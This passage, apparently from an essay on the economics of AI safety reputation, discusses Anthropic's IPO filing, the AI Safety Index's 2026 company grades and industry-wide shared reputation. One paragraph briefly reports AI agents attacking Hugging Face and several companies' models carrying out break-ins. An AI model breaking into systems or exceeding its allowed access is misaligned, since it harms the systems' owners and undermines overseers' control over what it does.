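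*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Anthropic also said that frequent releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and it released a new Opus model ten days after the essay. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later public filing as confirming that Anthropic would admit evaluators unilaterally but slow down only with the rest of the industry.

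Analysts wanted safety measures that protect sales. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised doubts about whether the company could keep growing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called safety central to Anthropic's brand but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards delay products. Investors who share these views would probably reward Birch for preventing an embarrassing hack but penalize it for holding back a finished model.

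### Grades for safety

The AI Safety Index should strengthen the effect of reputation, because it lets customers and investors compare developers without reading their policies. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged those results.

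| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got worse grades and only Meta improved. Changes in the grading may explain some of these differences, since the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new.

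The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering counts towards the score and gives reviewers more evidence, so a company can raise its grade by being more open without becoming safer. Endorsements also earn credit in the Index, such as support for an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

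Meta is the most plausible example of a company that a low grade might have improved, though nothing in this record indicates that the grade was the cause. Meta failed the first edition in 2024, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and has since risen to D+. Reviewers credited its more detailed safety framework and its rewards for people who find catastrophic flaws. But Meta had promised at the Seoul summit, months before the first grades came out, to publish a framework, and the institute linked the recent round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

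xAI reacted differently, if it reacted at all. It fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the Index began, did not return the survey. A company that expects a bad grade can stop cooperating with the people who award it.

The institute could measure its influence by checking whether companies make the changes it recommends to them sooner than similar changes it does not recommend.

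### When one company's accident hurts the rest

Chemical makers shared a reputation before they launched the Responsible Care programme. In 2008 Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began.

Alder therefore has a selfish reason to make Birch safer. Suppose an accident at Birch would cost Alder $5 billion in lost sales and tighter regulation, and outside testing would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 10% to 6%. Alder should be willing to spend up to $200 million a year to get Birch to adopt the testing. Publishing its testing methods or lobbying for a law would probably cost less.

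Birch has the opposite incentive. If the public judges six developers by their average, and Birch improves its own record by six points, the average rises by only one. Birch does all the work of improving but shares the credit with five competitors. It may prefer to rely on their good reputation instead, and a joint public promise would help it do so.

The chemical industry may have offered that kind of shelter. Investors became less likely to punish members for one another's accidents, although members' pollution fell no faster than non-members'. Grades such as the Index's would make it harder for Birch to hide. They would also give Alder less reason to help, because customers who could tell the two companies apart would blame Alder less for Birch's accident.

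AI developers shared a reputation in this way in 2026. Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in arguing that every company should have outside evaluators. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that an incident involving any frontier AI could turn the public against the whole industry. Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins by their own models, so no company could easily present itself as the exception.

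### Praise in the wrong place

On 24 February, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic weakened its main safety promise by dropping the commitment to pause unilaterally from its safety policy. Thousands of people then downloaded Claude that same week. The refusal was easier to understand because it concerned surveillance and weapons, while the policy was a long document about hypothetical models. A rival might reasonably conclude that one dramatic refusal helps its reputation more than years of keeping a technical commitment.

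Being known for safety can also bring harsher criticism. Max Tegmark told Axios that all the developers had given in to their incentives, but that Anthropic was perhaps "the most striking one" because it had always talked so much about safety. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the Department had used Claude there, and that the reported use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. People who had heard only that Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon may have expected stricter limits than the two it had set.

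The criticism did not noticeably hurt Anthropic's grade. The company received a B− for current harms, the area that includes military use, and no other company received a higher grade in that area.

Harsher treatment of endorsers may make their promises more credible, but it also gives other developers a reason never to promise anything. The Index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. A company that makes no pledge avoids that criticism, but it can still get a low grade, because the reviewers mark every developer against the same standard, whatever it has promised. Mistral came last the first time the Index included it.
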